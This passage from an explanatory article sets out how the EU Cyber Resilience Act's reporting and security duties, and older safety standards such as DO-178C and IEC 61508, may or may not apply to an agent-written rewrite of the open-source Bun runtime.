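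The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer, because it covers most software products sold in the EU. Under the text adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, as well as severe security incidents, since 11 September 2026. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. From 11 December 2027, when most other duties start, manufacturers must assess security risks, sell products free of known exploitable vulnerabilities, list the main software components and provide security updates, usually for at least five years. They can assess their own compliance for most products.

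People who publish open-source software without commercial activity have no manufacturer's duties under the Act, and organisations that support it for commercial use without selling it have lighter duties. Bun is open source but belongs to a company that uses it in a commercial product, so its status may be disputed. A company that sells a product containing Bun has a clearer duty to take due care that Bun doesn't make the product insecure. The Act could therefore lead Bun's commercial users to ask for evidence about the rewrite.

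The Act sets no failure rate and doesn't require a new version to behave like the old one. Its duties are the same whether a person or an agent wrote the code. DO-178C (2011) and the edition of IEC 61508 that Ladkin and Littlewood discuss (2010) both predate coding agents. Newer AI standards don't necessarily cover code written by agents. ISO/PAS 8800, which Salako and Muhammad also survey, deals with AI that operates as part of a vehicle's safety systems rather than ordinary code that an AI wrote.
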